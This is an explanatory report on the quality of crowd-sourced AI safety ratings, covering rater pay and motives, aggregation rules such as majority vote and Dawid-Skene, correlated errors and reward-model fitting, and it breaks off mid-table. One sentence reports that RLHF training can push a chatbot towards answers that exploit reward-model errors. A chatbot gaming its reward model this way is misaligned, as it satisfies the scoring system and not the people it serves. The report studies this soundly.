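# Crowd-sourced AI safety judgements: whether raters' motives or the aggregation method limits their quality

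## What a crowd's safety judgement is and where error enters

Crowd-sourced AI safety judgements are verdicts that large numbers of people give on how AI systems behave, such as whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, whether the chatbot should have refused a request, or which of two answers is better. Companies and researchers collect these verdicts from paid workers on online marketplaces, volunteers and ordinary users, and combine them into labels, scores or rankings. In this report, a "rater" is anyone who gives a verdict, paid or unpaid.

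Developers use raters because nobody has a formula for measuring harm. Questions of safety and tone rarely have a single correct response, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and most people find it far easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

Crowd judgements vary a great deal in quality. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) divides research on crowdsourcing quality into two branches. One treats raters' motives as the weak point and tries to change how raters behave through pay, game-like rewards and the assignment of questions. The other takes the answers as given and tries to improve the aggregation rule, the procedure that combines many answers into one. A developer with a limited budget would want to know which to fix, but it may be that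 neither is at fault and that many raters have no settled opinion on the question or disagree about values.

### From a request to a score

In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot that they have swallowed twice the recommended dose of a common painkiller and asks whether to worry. One candidate answer declines to discuss medicines and suggests seeing a doctor. The other states the daily limit, lists warning signs and gives the number of a poison helpline. In a preference comparison, a rater reads the request, both answers and a page of instructions, then picks the better answer. In other designs, the rater sees one answer and marks it harmful or harmless, or scores its harmfulness from 0 to 100.

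By then the developer has already made choices that affect the reply. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists them as who may rate, what the instructions ask, how the developer checks the replies and how it combines them. Developers usually check replies with gold questions and inter-rater agreement. A gold question is an item with a known answer, placed among the ordinary ones. When a rater fails too many, the platform typically discards all of that rater's answers and gives the items to somebody else, which takes time and money. Inter-rater agreement is the rate at which different raters give the same answer to the same item, usually corrected for the agreement expected by chance.

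Several raters judge each pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for practitioners, describes a set-up with three raters per pair, at $2 to $5 a comparison, in which the developer drops every pair with less than 70% agreement. Two against one is 67%, so the developer keeps only unanimous pairs. If just one of the three raters prefers the cautious refusal, the painkiller case never reaches the model.

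The surviving comparisons most often go into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that a second model, fitted to human judgements, scores highly. The second model is the reward model. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single number, and fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

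P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. If four raters out of five prefer the answer with the poison line, the gap that best fits their votes is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices across all comparisons as probable as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying far from its starting version. Liu and colleagues warn that this training can push the chatbot towards answers that exploit errors in the reward model. A mistake shared by raters can therefore do more damage here than a wrong label in a spreadsheet.

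RLHF aggregates raters' judgements within the training objective, without a separate vote count, so its aggregation rule is easy to overlook. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) describes how major open projects handle their data. Raters answer on a scale with several steps, from "much better" to "much worse". Developers then reduce the replies to a preference for one answer or the other, sometimes with a category for ties, and training proceeds as if someone had averaged these coarse replies.

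The same verdicts have other uses. In a safety test, a developer has raters label a sample of answers and reports the share that a majority marked harmful, or checks an automatic filter against the labels. In a ranking, votes on pairs of answers yield a score for each competing model. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for the number of votes needed, which is 2.63 divided by the square of the preferred model's lead over 50%. If a model wins 56% of its comparisons, its lead is 0.06, and a study needs about 731 votes for a 90% chance of detecting it. This is the best case, in which every vote is independent of the others.

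### Motives and rules

A motive is whatever leads a rater to take part and to rate carefully. In *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018) list money, gifts, reputation badges and status as inducements, and note that volunteering has also worked, with Wikipedia as the standard example. They also discuss malicious workers, who set out to cheat or manipulate the output. Support for a cause also motivates some safety raters, who rate chatbots because they worry about AI or want a particular company to do well.

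Jin and colleagues say that motivation governs how much effort a rater puts into each answer and how truthfully the rater replies, and they treat expertise separately. The distinction is useful because different motives harm judgements in different ways. A rater paid a few cents per item gains by hurrying, and so puts in less effort. A partisan who wants one company's model to win may study both answers closely and then misreport which is better. Volunteers who join out of alarm about AI can be careful and honest and still call more answers harmful than the general public would, because their motive has affected who takes part.

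The common aggregation rules are the majority vote, the mean and the weighted vote. Suppose five raters score the poison-line answer for harmfulness at 10, 15, 20, 25 and 90. Four of the five put it below the midpoint, so the majority vote is "harmless". The mean is 32. If the fifth rater did badly on the gold questions and the developer gives that score a quarter of the usual weight, the mean drops to 22. Some methods estimate each rater's reliability from the raters' answers alone, without gold questions. The best known is the Dawid-Skene model.

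The 90 could come from someone clicking at random, a saboteur, or the one nurse in the group, who noticed that the stated limit is too high for people with liver disease. The rules differ in how much that score affects the result, but nobody can tell from the five scores alone which of these people gave it.

### What more votes repair

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classical argument for trusting a crowd in 1785. In the modern form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of each other, the probability that the majority is right grows with the number of voters (taking odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

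Let five independent raters each be right 70% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are, and the probabilities add up as follows:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

If five independent raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 83.7% of the time. If carelessness turns a fifth of the votes into coin flips, individual accuracy falls to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%, and the majority's to 78.0%. With seven such raters the majority reaches 81.6%, and with nine it reaches 84.5%, slightly better than the original five. The developer can therefore offset the carelessness by paying for four more raters, and this is cheaper if careless ratings cost less than five ninths as much as careful ones.

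Sabotage takes many more raters to correct. If the same fifth of the votes always goes to the wrong answer, individual accuracy falls to 56% and the majority of five raters is correct only 61% of the time. Matching the accuracy of five honest raters then takes about 65 raters. If saboteurs supply more than two sevenths of the votes (about 29%), individual accuracy drops below one half, and adding raters makes the majority less likely to be right.

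Much depends on the assumption that careless raters answer at random. A bored rater may click the left-hand answer every time, which amounts to answering at random if the developer shuffles the order. But bored raters who mark everything "harmless" all err in the same direction, and shuffling does not help. In *Decision System Engineering*, a mathematical model of panels and the errors their members share, Arbuzov (2026) notes that swapping the order of two answers similarly cancels an AI judge's preference for whichever comes first, but not its preference for the longer one.

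### Errors that raters share

Condorcet's assumption of independence is a strong one, and keeping raters apart does not guarantee it, since votes can be correlated even when no voter influences another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts and working conditions. For example, a fluent, courteous answer that gives the wrong drug dose will mislead many raters even if they work separately.

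When some items mislead most raters, adding raters may not raise the majority's accuracy past a certain point. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on four fifths of the items and 30% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. Their average accuracy is 70%. The majority vote of five raters is then right 78.6% of the time, compared with 83.7% if each rater were 70% accurate on every item. With a thousand raters it is right only about 80% of the time, because a large crowd gets nearly all the straightforward items right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the crowd grows, its error rate tends to the probability that shared circumstances push individual accuracy below one half. If those circumstances lower accuracy but leave it above one half, the majority still converges on the truth. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026)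 traces the literature on correlated votes back to a 1992 paper by Ladha, who showed that negative dependence, where one group tends to be right when another is wrong, can instead improve a majority, even if some of its members know little.

For scores the arithmetic is simpler. Let s be the standard deviation of one rater's error and r the correlation between the errors of any two raters. The variance of the mean of n ratings is

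s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n,

which Arbuzov writes in the equivalent form s²[r + (1 − r)/n]. The second version makes the limit easy to see: as n grows, the term with n in it vanishes and s²r remains. To get the mean squared error, the measure of accuracy in *When is a crowd wise?* (2014), one adds the square of any bias that all the raters have in common. Correlation and bias are both forms of shared error, but they differ in how they behave from item to item. A correlated error may run high on one item and low on the next, moving many raters together each time. A shared bias is a constant lean, as when the whole crowd scores everything ten points too harmful.

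With s = 20 points on a 100-point scale, the typical error of the mean (the square root of the mean squared error) comes out like this:

| Raters | Independent errors | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.2 and a shared bias of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 22.4 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 15.6 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 13.5 |
| No limit | 0 | 8.9 | 13.4 |

Even if raters' errors correlate at just 0.2, going from five raters to a hundred reduces the error only from 12 points to 9.1. No crowd of any size gets below 8.9, the error five fully independent raters would have. In a more extreme example from Arbuzov, twelve evaluators have biases that correlate at 0.9. Averaging their judgements shrinks chance error to 0.29 of a single evaluator's but removes bias only about as well as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, so the average looks precise but is nearly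 as biased as one person's judgement.

The table's middle column can be used to work out how motives affect the error. If low pay makes raters careless, and this adds a further independent error of 20 points to every rating, it takes twelve raters to bring the error down to about 12 points, the same as with five careful raters. If a common motive, such as hostility to a company, instead pushes everyone's scores up by 10 points, even an unlimited number of raters leaves an error of 13.4 points, which is worse than with five neutral raters. A developer can, within reason, offset carelessness by paying for more raters. To deal with a motive that pushes many people the same way, the developer has to recruit different people or use a rule that corrects for the bias, which requires knowing what the bias is.

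Raters' shared errors don't always come from their motives. Psychologists have long described leniency, a rater's tendency to mark everything high, and the halo error, in which one striking feature affects the scores on every other criterion. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) reports that crowd workers' scores bunched together when they judged several criteria at once, probably a sign of the halo error. A rater who likes an answer's tone may well score it as safer too, without meaning to mislead anyone.

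*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured shared error in a panel of AI judges, which some developers now use as a cheaper substitute for people. Nine language models labelled the same 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The correlation among human raters on safety questions could be higher or lower, and it probably depends on how alike the raters are.

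### What "quality" means

These calculations measure distance from a correct answer, but for safety judgements it is often unclear what that answer would be. Coyne distinguishes three roles raters may have.

In the first, raters are an extension of the designers. The developer knows what it wants but cannot review a hundred thousand answers, so raters try to reply as the developer would. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they chose raters partly by how well they agreed with the researchers' own labels. Here it makes sense for designers to write the gold questions and to treat disagreement as noise. If company policy is to refuse medical questions, the refusal is the better answer for this purpose in the painkiller case, even if a room full of doctors would prefer the other one.

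Raters can also serve as sources of evidence. In an RLHF study of the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let their workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne reads this as treating the workers' views as independent information. How to use that information depends on what it is about. Whether the stated dose is correct is a factual question, so expertise counts and Condorcet's reasoning applies. But if the question is whether the community finds an answer offensive, a 60 to 40 split is itself the finding, and a majority vote would discard it. High inter-rater agreement is not a sign of quality in that case, because the community itself may be divided.

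In the last role, authority, the raters act as a small legislature. Their decision binds the developer because they are a random or representative sample of the public. Coyne suggests this role for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a disputed election or decline to answer. An authority can settle a question that has no correct answer. An unrepresentative panel or bought votes would spoil the result, but a leaning that the panel shares with the public would not be an error.

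The same answers can therefore be good in one role and bad in another. A developer that wants to know community standards defeats that purpose if it removes the raters who disagree with its own staff, and Coyne finds milder conflicts of this kind throughout the published work. Many instructions do not tell raters which role they have, so one may guess at company policy, another may consult their conscience, and a third may imagine what the neighbours would say. Coyne thinks this may partly explain why agreement between raters is so often low. If so, some of the trouble lies in the wording of the task, and neither better pay nor better statistics would fix it. Liu and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in statistical modelling, where one has to decide whether the target is an average preference, a subgroup's, an individual's or some compromise among them before fitting a richer model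 of raters who differ.

### Telling the causes apart

Arbuzov splits a rater's error into a bias shared by all raters, a bias shared within a group (for instance, because its members had similar training), the rater's own bias, and noise that varies each time. A single batch of answers mixes all four. Separating the effect of raters' motives from that of the aggregation rule requires a comparison that changes one and holds everything else fixed.

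To test whether raters' motives affect their judgements, a researcher can have two groups judge the same items under the same instructions, paying one a flat fee and the other a bonus or nothing, and then combine each group's answers in the same way. The comparison works best when the researcher assigns raters to the groups at random. Otherwise the different terms attract different people, and a gap between paid workers and volunteers may reflect their education or politics more than their effort.

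One can also keep the answers and change the rule for combining them, at almost no extra cost. Kagrecha and colleagues did this with replies from 39 crowdworkers in Thailand to 1,020 questions about social attitudes. They used some raters' replies to predict how the rest would answer, first with a simple average (pulled slightly towards the overall pattern), then with a small neural network that had learned how individual raters' scores relate to the group's. To match the average of 18 raters, the network needed about 17 on yes-or-no answers and about 10 on a five-point scale. Changing the rule therefore made a substantial difference only when the answers were more detailed, and the network first needed training data from additional raters, which offsets part of the saving.

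Finally, researchers can ask the same rater the same question again some time later. This improves the estimate less than asking another person would, because the second reply repeats the rater's own lean, but it is hard to replace as a way to diagnose error. Raters who reverse themselves may have been careless, which gold questions help to check. If they were careful, many of them probably had no opinion to report, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. If each rater gives the same verdict twice but the raters still disagree with one another, they may be applying different standards, or the instructions may have left them answering different questions.

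## Planet Hunters: volunteers and paid workers on the same task

Planet Hunters is a website, opened in December 2010, where volunteers search telescope data for planets around other stars. Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, gave the same task to paid workers under three pay schemes. The experiment was unrelated to AI, but it compared raters with different motives on the same items, and those items had right answers, which safety judgements often lack.

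### Dips in starlight

The Kepler space telescope recorded the brightness of more than 160,000 stars about every half hour. A graph of one star's readings over time is called a light curve. If a planet passes between its star and the telescope, it blocks some of the light and the curve dips for anything from two hours to a few dozen. Astronomers call this a transit. The share of light lost is

(planet's radius / star's radius)²,

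so to a distant observer Jupiter would dim the Sun by about 1% and the Earth by only 0.01%. Stars also vary by themselves and the telescope adds noise, so it is often unclear whether a small dip is a planet. In the experiment, each worker saw about 35 days of readings at a time, could zoom in, and drew a box around every suspected transit.

The Planet Hunters team had added simulated transits to some real light curves to find out how many transits the volunteers were missing. Mao and colleagues chose 250 of these curves, with up to six simulated transits each, and 750 curves with no known transits. They graded difficulty by dividing the typical jump between neighbouring readings (the noise) by the depth of the transit. A transit is five times as deep as the noise at 0.2 and equal to it at 1.0. Volunteers had already marked all the curves, so their answers were available for comparison.

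The researchers scored the boxes on precision, the share of a rater's boxes that contain a real transit, and recall, the share of real transits that the rater boxed. Someone who draws five boxes on a curve with four transits, and gets three right, has a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%. Drawing boxes everywhere raises recall but lowers precision, and boxing only the obvious dips does the reverse. A rater who looks for harmful chatbot answers faces the same trade-off between false alarms and misses.

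### Three ways of paying

The paid workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Mao and colleagues randomly assigned them to be paid per box drawn, per light curve or per minute, and a banner showed each worker's running total. None of the schemes rewarded accuracy. In theory, a worker who cared only about money would draw boxes everywhere if paid per box, click through as fast as possible if paid per curve, and sit idle if paid per minute. To limit such behaviour, the researchers required at least five seconds on each curve, allowed at most eight boxes and ended the session after three minutes of inactivity.

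In a pilot, Mao and colleagues set the rates so that anyone who worked like a volunteer would earn $4.80 an hour under every payment scheme. The paid workers were faster than the volunteers, and those paid per mark also drew 1.96 boxes per curve, compared with the volunteers' 1.25. Workers paid per mark earned $10.99 an hour, and those paid per curve earned $8.06. The groups now differed in how much they earned as well as in how they were paid, and workers had begun to compare their pay on internet forums. The researchers therefore cut the per-mark and per-curve rates and ran the experiment again with 356 new workers, who marked over 17,000 light curves.

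| Group | Workers | Earnings per hour | Seconds per curve | Marks per curve | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | – | unpaid | 50 (may include extra questions) | 1.25 | 0.656 | 0.518 |
| 1.97 cents per mark | 118 | $4.80 | 28 | 1.90 | 0.635 | 0.485 |
| 3.31 cents per curve | 121 | $5.58 | 21 | 1.38 | 0.660 | 0.454 |
| 8 cents per minute | 117 | $4.80 | 35 | 1.35 | 0.713 | 0.497 |

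The volunteers found slightly more of the transits than any paid group, but workers paid by the minute raised fewer false alarms. The three paid groups differed from one another about as much as paid raters differed from unpaid ones, so the method of payment seems to have mattered about as much as whether raters were paid at all.

Workers paid per curve hurried and missed the most transits, but at these rates each of their readings cost about 3.3 cents, compared with 4.6 cents for workers paid by the minute. An employer could therefore buy seven fast readings for the price of five slow ones. If different people miss different transits, seven hurried raters may well find more together than five careful ones. Mao and colleagues scored workers individually and did not combine their answers, so the experiment can't show whether they would.

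Paying per mark is harder to correct for. Workers paid this way drew 41% more boxes than those paid by the minute, for the same hourly earnings, but found no more of the simulated transits. Mao and colleagues had predicted something like this. A person who earns two cents for calling an ambiguous dip a planet may come to see more planets without being consciously dishonest. The scheme pushes everyone in the same direction, so it produces a shared error.

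The precision scores probably understate how many extra boxes the per-mark workers drew. Recall divided by precision gives the number of boxes drawn for each real transit, and by this measure the per-mark workers drew only about 10% more than the per-minute workers. Most of the extra boxes were therefore probably on the curves without simulated transits, which the precision scores seem to leave out.

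The damage from false marks depends on how the employer combines the answers. Averaging the number of transits each worker reports would give too high a count, however many workers took part. Keeping only the dips that most workers had boxed would remove false marks scattered at random, but not those concentrated on the same few noisy dips. A developer who paid raters for each harmful answer they flagged would have a similar problem, and would find it harder to detect without known answers to check against.

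### Hard curves and worried workers

All the groups did worse as the transits became harder to see, but the volunteers' scores fell more slowly. On the easiest curves, the volunteers raised more false alarms than workers paid per curve or per minute. On the hardest curves, they were significantly more precise than workers paid per curve or per mark. The volunteers and the per-mark workers also found the most transits on those curves. The volunteers included many one-time visitors and some dedicated amateur astronomers, and this mixture may explain the pattern, though Mao and colleagues did not test it.

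Developers tend to pick clear cases for gold questions because they can be sure of the answers. If Mao and colleagues had likewise tested raters' precision only on their clearest curves, they would have ranked the volunteers below workers paid per curve, even though those workers did worse than the volunteers on the hardest curves.

The paid workers also cared more about quality than the simple economic theory assumes. About a fifth of the reasons they gave for stopping were doubts about whether their work was good enough. Very few workers said that they had reached a target for money or time. Some of those with doubts feared for their approval rating, since Mechanical Turk employers can reject poor work and many only accept workers with few rejections. Others didn't want to hand in bad data. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) also reports that Mechanical Turk workers treat all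 pay as partly dependent on performance, because they expect employers to reject very poor work. All three schemes therefore rewarded accuracy to some degree. Mao and colleagues suspect that some workers would take less care for an employer with lower standards.

The comparison with volunteers is weaker than the comparison among pay schemes. The researchers assigned paid workers to schemes at random, whereas the volunteers had chosen astronomy as a pastime, and some of them knew a lot about it. The volunteers also used a different version of the website, with its own tutorial and extra questions for registered users. Because the groups differed in motive, knowledge and software, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap in scores was due to motive. Mao and colleagues add that the results may not hold for other tasks.

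### Higher pay and a better cause

A cleaner way to test the effect of interest in the work is to pay everyone and vary what they believe the work is for. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired 2,471 people from the United States and India on Mechanical Turk to click on the centres of cells in medical images. They told one group, chosen at random, that the cells were tumours and that the work would help cancer researchers. They told a second group only that they were marking "objects of interest". They told a third group the same thing, but added that their work would be thrown away. The first image paid 10 cents, and the rate fell by a cent an image to a minimum of 2 cents.

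The good cause made people do more work. In the cancer group, 81% of people completed at least one image and 46% completed five or more, compared with 76% and 37% of those told nothing about the purpose. Accuracy, measured as the share of cells marked within two pixels of the centre, rose by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. People told their work would be discarded labelled about as many images as those told nothing, but their accuracy was 7 points lower. The true gap may be larger, because more of this group left before labelling anything, and Chandler and Kapelner presume that those who left would have done worse than those who stayed.

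The people whose work was to be discarded may have taken less care because they knew nobody would check their clicks, rather than because the work seemed pointless. In a survey afterwards, they did not rate the task as significantly less meaningful than those who were told nothing. If so, the result fits the Planet Hunters workers' worries about rejection, because in both cases people take more care when they expect someone to look at their work.

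Higher pay does little to improve accuracy in most of these studies. Mao and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Mason and Watts in which higher pay per task led people to complete more tasks but not to do them better. *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance* (Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues, 2011) found the same effect of pay, but also found that an appeal to a good cause improved quality. Chandler and Kapelner could not clearly show that improvement. However, some experiments have found that bonuses for correct answers help.

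### Where volunteers did far better

Other comparisons favour unpaid raters by a wide margin, mostly on difficult tasks. In *To Play or Not to Play*, Krause and Kizilcec (2015) compared people who labelled items in a computer game with people who were paid to label them. The two groups did equally well on a simple task, but on a complex one the players averaged 92% and the paid workers 78%.

Gandhi, Spatharioti and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of Paid and Volunteer Image Labeling in Citizen Science*, found a larger gap. Healthy Gulf, an environmental group in the southern United States, had asked people whether aerial photographs of the Louisiana coast showed a given pattern, such as erosion or damage from oil and gas works. The volunteers' majority vote agreed with experts 89.6% of the time, and the paid workers' majority vote 70.4%. Answering "no" every time would have agreed with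 experts 67.1% of the time, so the paid workers' votes provided very little information.

Each image had about 48 votes from volunteers and only about 5 from paid workers, but this explains little of the difference. When the researchers randomly sampled the volunteers' votes to match the smaller number, accuracy fell only to 86.5%. The pay scheme may explain more, because Healthy Gulf paid each worker a flat $1.30 regardless of how many images they labelled or how carefully they did it.

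Gandhi and colleagues also replaced the majority vote with the Dawid-Skene model. The paid workers' accuracy rose by 12.5 points and the volunteers' fell by 6.7 points, leaving both groups at 82.9%. On a second set of photographs, the model made both groups' labels less accurate. The researchers could not explain why, but the results suggest that the same aggregation rule can improve labels from careless raters but reduce the accuracy of labels from careful ones.

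A further comparison, among the volunteers themselves, bears more directly on motive. Members of Healthy Gulf presumably cared more about the wetlands than people who had come across the project elsewhere. Among volunteers who answered a survey at the end, members labelled 307 images on average and non-members 195, but both groups were right 79.0% of the time. As with the cancer images, commitment to a cause went with more work but no visible gain in accuracy. Gandhi and colleagues analysed a finished project, in which the paid workers had labelled the main set of photographs months after most of the volunteers. They did not test their results for statistical significance.

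Wallace, Massachi and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of timing in *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions*. They run Drafty, a public spreadsheet of computer science professors that anyone can edit, and in spring 2023 they compared changes by ordinary visitors with changes by 115 people hired through Prolific, another marketplace for online work. They checked about 340 changes from each group by hand and found that 96% of the visitors' were correct, compared with 76% of the paid workers'. The gap was largest for the year a professor joined the university, which often takes some searching to find. Visitors got it right 94% of the time and paid workers 50%. Visitors were right about the professor's research area 96% of the time and paid workers 63%. Both groups scored 98% on the name of the university, which the paid workers had been given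 in their instructions.

These figures do not show how pay would have changed the same people's work. Visitors could correct whatever they knew, perhaps about their own department, whereas each paid worker had to find a missing professor at a particular university and fill in every column. In the accompanying survey, visitors also rated their own knowledge of computer science much higher than the paid workers rated theirs. Some of the paid workers' mistakes, such as blank cells, look like a lack of effort, but others, such as confusing artificial intelligence with machine learning, look like a lack of knowledge, which higher pay would not fix. When Wallace and colleagues paid $8, $12 or $16 an hour, accuracy was 79%, 76% and 73% respectively, with no statistically significant difference.

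Across these studies, motive seems to matter less than the headline figures suggest. The largest gaps between volunteers and paid workers come from comparisons in which the volunteers chose the subject and often knew more about it. In the experiments that assigned people at random, the differences were mostly a few percentage points, and what people were paid for mattered more than how much they were paid.

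### Does pay drive out interest?

If volunteers do at least as well as paid workers, a project might worry that paying the volunteers would make their work worse. Economists and psychologists call this effect motivation crowding. A reward can make an enjoyable activity feel like a chore, or make people feel controlled, so they put in less effort than they did unpaid. Field experiments have found cases in which payment reduced volunteers' effort.

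*Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 41 studies, mainly of people who write free software. If money displaces enjoyment, people who are paid or who value money should enjoy the work less. In the 11 samples that measured both enjoyment and money, they enjoyed it slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21. Enjoyment and money were about equally good predictors of how much people contributed, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.25.

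This is somewhat reassuring for a project that wants to start paying, but it doesn't rule out crowding. Companies may hire the volunteers who already enjoy the work most, which would produce a positive correlation even if each of them enjoyed it a little less afterwards. Researchers would have to follow the same people before and after pay begins to find out whether that happens. In one comparison, enjoyment was a much weaker predictor of effort in settings with monetary rewards, which did look like crowding. But three of the four samples without rewards came from a single article, and Omidmand and Nosratabadi do not consider the comparison a valid test.

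The meta-analysis also measures how much people contribute and whether they intend to continue, but not how accurate they are. Omidmand and Nosratabadi cite a 2014 meta-analysis of performance at school and work by Cerasoli and colleagues, in which incentives predicted quantity better than quality, while interest in the work predicted quality better. Pay could therefore maintain or increase the number of judgements while making each one a little worse, and Omidmand and Nosratabadi's data would not show it.

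### From planets to harm

Results about planets and wetlands apply best to the safety judgements that most resemble those tasks. One useful test of resemblance is whether a worker who tries harder can do better. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* found that paying for performance improved only these "effort-responsive" tasks. Finding a faint transit is effort-responsive, and so is checking whether a chatbot has given the right daily limit for a painkiller. Deciding whether the chatbot's tone is condescending probably is not, at least once the rater has read the answer properly, because more thought may then change the verdict without making it more accurate.

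The raters' role also matters. Raters who apply a company policy carelessly will miss violations, much as hurried raters miss planets. When raters report their own views, knowledge of the subject matters less and who volunteers matters more. An amateur astronomer's enthusiasm need not distort the result, and the Planet Hunters volunteers drew the fewest boxes of any group. Alarm about AI is more likely to bias a volunteer's judgements of a chatbot. The Healthy Gulf members also had a cause and were as accurate as everyone else, but they were answering a factual question that experts could check.

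Mao and colleagues could tell that the extra marks were mostly mistakes only because someone had put known planets into the data. Without those planets, an employer would have seen that workers paid per mark reported 41% more transits for the same hourly wage, and might well have chosen to pay per mark.

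## Seventeen aggregation methods applied to the same answers

The pay experiments changed raters' motives and scored each person's answers separately. In *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (2017), Zheng, Li and colleagues changed only the aggregation rule. They tested 17 rules on five sets of answers from crowd workers, applying every rule that suited each set and checking the resulting labels against known answers. Three rules (the majority vote, the mean and the median) treat all raters alike. The other 14 use the raters' answers to estimate how much weight each rater deserves. Many of these build on a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for combining doctors' diagnoses.

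### How Dawid-Skene works

Dawid-Skene estimates a table of errors for each rater. If the question is whether an answer is harmful or safe, the table records how often the rater says "harmful" about harmful answers and how often about safe ones. Nobody knows at the start which answers are harmful, so the method begins with a guess and improves it:

1. Label every item by majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as true and work out each rater's table of errors.
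3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability that each item is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities settle.

Step 3 uses the formula

odds that an item is harmful = (share of items that are harmful / share that are safe) × the product, over all its raters, of P(rater's vote | harmful) / P(rater's vote | safe).

In an invented example, three raters judge ten chatbot answers, and one of them, Carl, calls everything safe.

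| Chatbot answers | Ana | Ben | Carl | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | harmful | harmful | safe | harmful |
| 4 and 5 | harmful | safe | safe | safe |
| 6 to 10 | safe | safe | safe | safe |

Carl rates all ten answers "safe", including the three that the majority labelled harmful. He is equally likely to say "safe" whether an answer is harmful or safe, so his vote multiplies the odds by 1 and has no effect, even though nobody has checked his work. A rule that gave each rater a single accuracy score would put Carl at 70%, because he matches the majority label on seven of the ten answers, and would keep counting his votes.

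Without Carl, the labels for answers 4 and 5 depend on Ana and Ben, who disagree. Judged against the majority labels, Ben has never missed a harmful answer, so his "safe" votes decide and the labels don't change. But the votes are equally consistent with Ana being right and Ben having missed two harmful answers.

A fourth, attentive rater could help to settle it, and so could a gold question. Suppose the developer has an expert check answer 4, and it turns out to be harmful. Ben has now missed one of four harmful answers, and Ana has raised a false alarm on one of the six remaining answers, number 5. The odds that answer 5 is harmful are

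(4/6) × (1 ÷ 1/6) × (1/4 ÷ 1) × 1 = 1,

which is a probability of 50%. In the next round, answer 5 counts as half harmful and half safe. This lowers the estimate of Ben's reliability and raises Ana's, and the probability climbs to 75%, then 87.5%, and eventually close to 100%. Answer 5 ends up with the label "harmful" even though two of its three raters called it safe.

One checked answer is too little evidence for near-certainty. A variant called Learning from Crowds (LFC) gives less extreme estimates because it adds prior assumptions about each rater's table, which a few answers can't easily outweigh.

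Dawid-Skene also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If Ben had called everything safe too, the majority would have labelled all ten answers safe, and the method would have counted Ana's five flags as false alarms. It can discount one inattentive rater in an attentive group, but it discounts the raters without a fault when most of the group shares it.

Other rules describe raters more simply or items in more detail. ZenCrowd gives each rater one accuracy score, and CATD does the same but raises the score for raters who have answered many questions. GLAD gives each rater a skill q and each item an ease d, and sets the probability of a correct answer at 1 / (1 + e^(−dq)). *SQUARE* (Sheshadri and Lease, 2013), an earlier comparison of such rules, points out that many raters label only a few items, so rules that estimate more about each rater are more likely to fit random variation.

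### How much the rule mattered

For one dataset, raters had looked at 8,315 pairs of shop listings and said whether both described the same product, with three raters to a pair. Only about 12% of the pairs matched, so calling every pair different would be right 88% of the time. Zheng and colleagues therefore also report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for the matches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

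The majority vote had an F1 of 59.1%, and Dawid-Skene had 71.6%. Raters were good at recognising different products, since one discrepancy is enough, but they often missed true matches, which require checking every detail. A vote for "same" was therefore better evidence than a vote for "different". Dawid-Skene can use this because its tables record the two kinds of error separately, whereas a single accuracy score per rater combines them. Safety labels may well have a similar imbalance, because a hurried rater who skims a long answer is more likely to overlook something harmful than to imagine it.

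In one of two other datasets, each of 1,000 tweets had 20 raters, who judged whether it was positive about a company. In the other, each document had about five raters, who chose one of four options for how relevant it was to a topic.

| Rule | What it estimates | Product matching (F1, %) | Tweets (accuracy, %) | Relevance (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | nothing about raters | 59.1 | 93.3 | 54.2 |
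| ZenCrowd | one score per rater | 63.6 | 95.1 | 48.2 |
| CATD | one score per rater, raised for long records | 65.9 | 95.5 | 45.3 |
| GLAD | skill of raters, ease of items | 60.2 | 95.2 | 53.6 |
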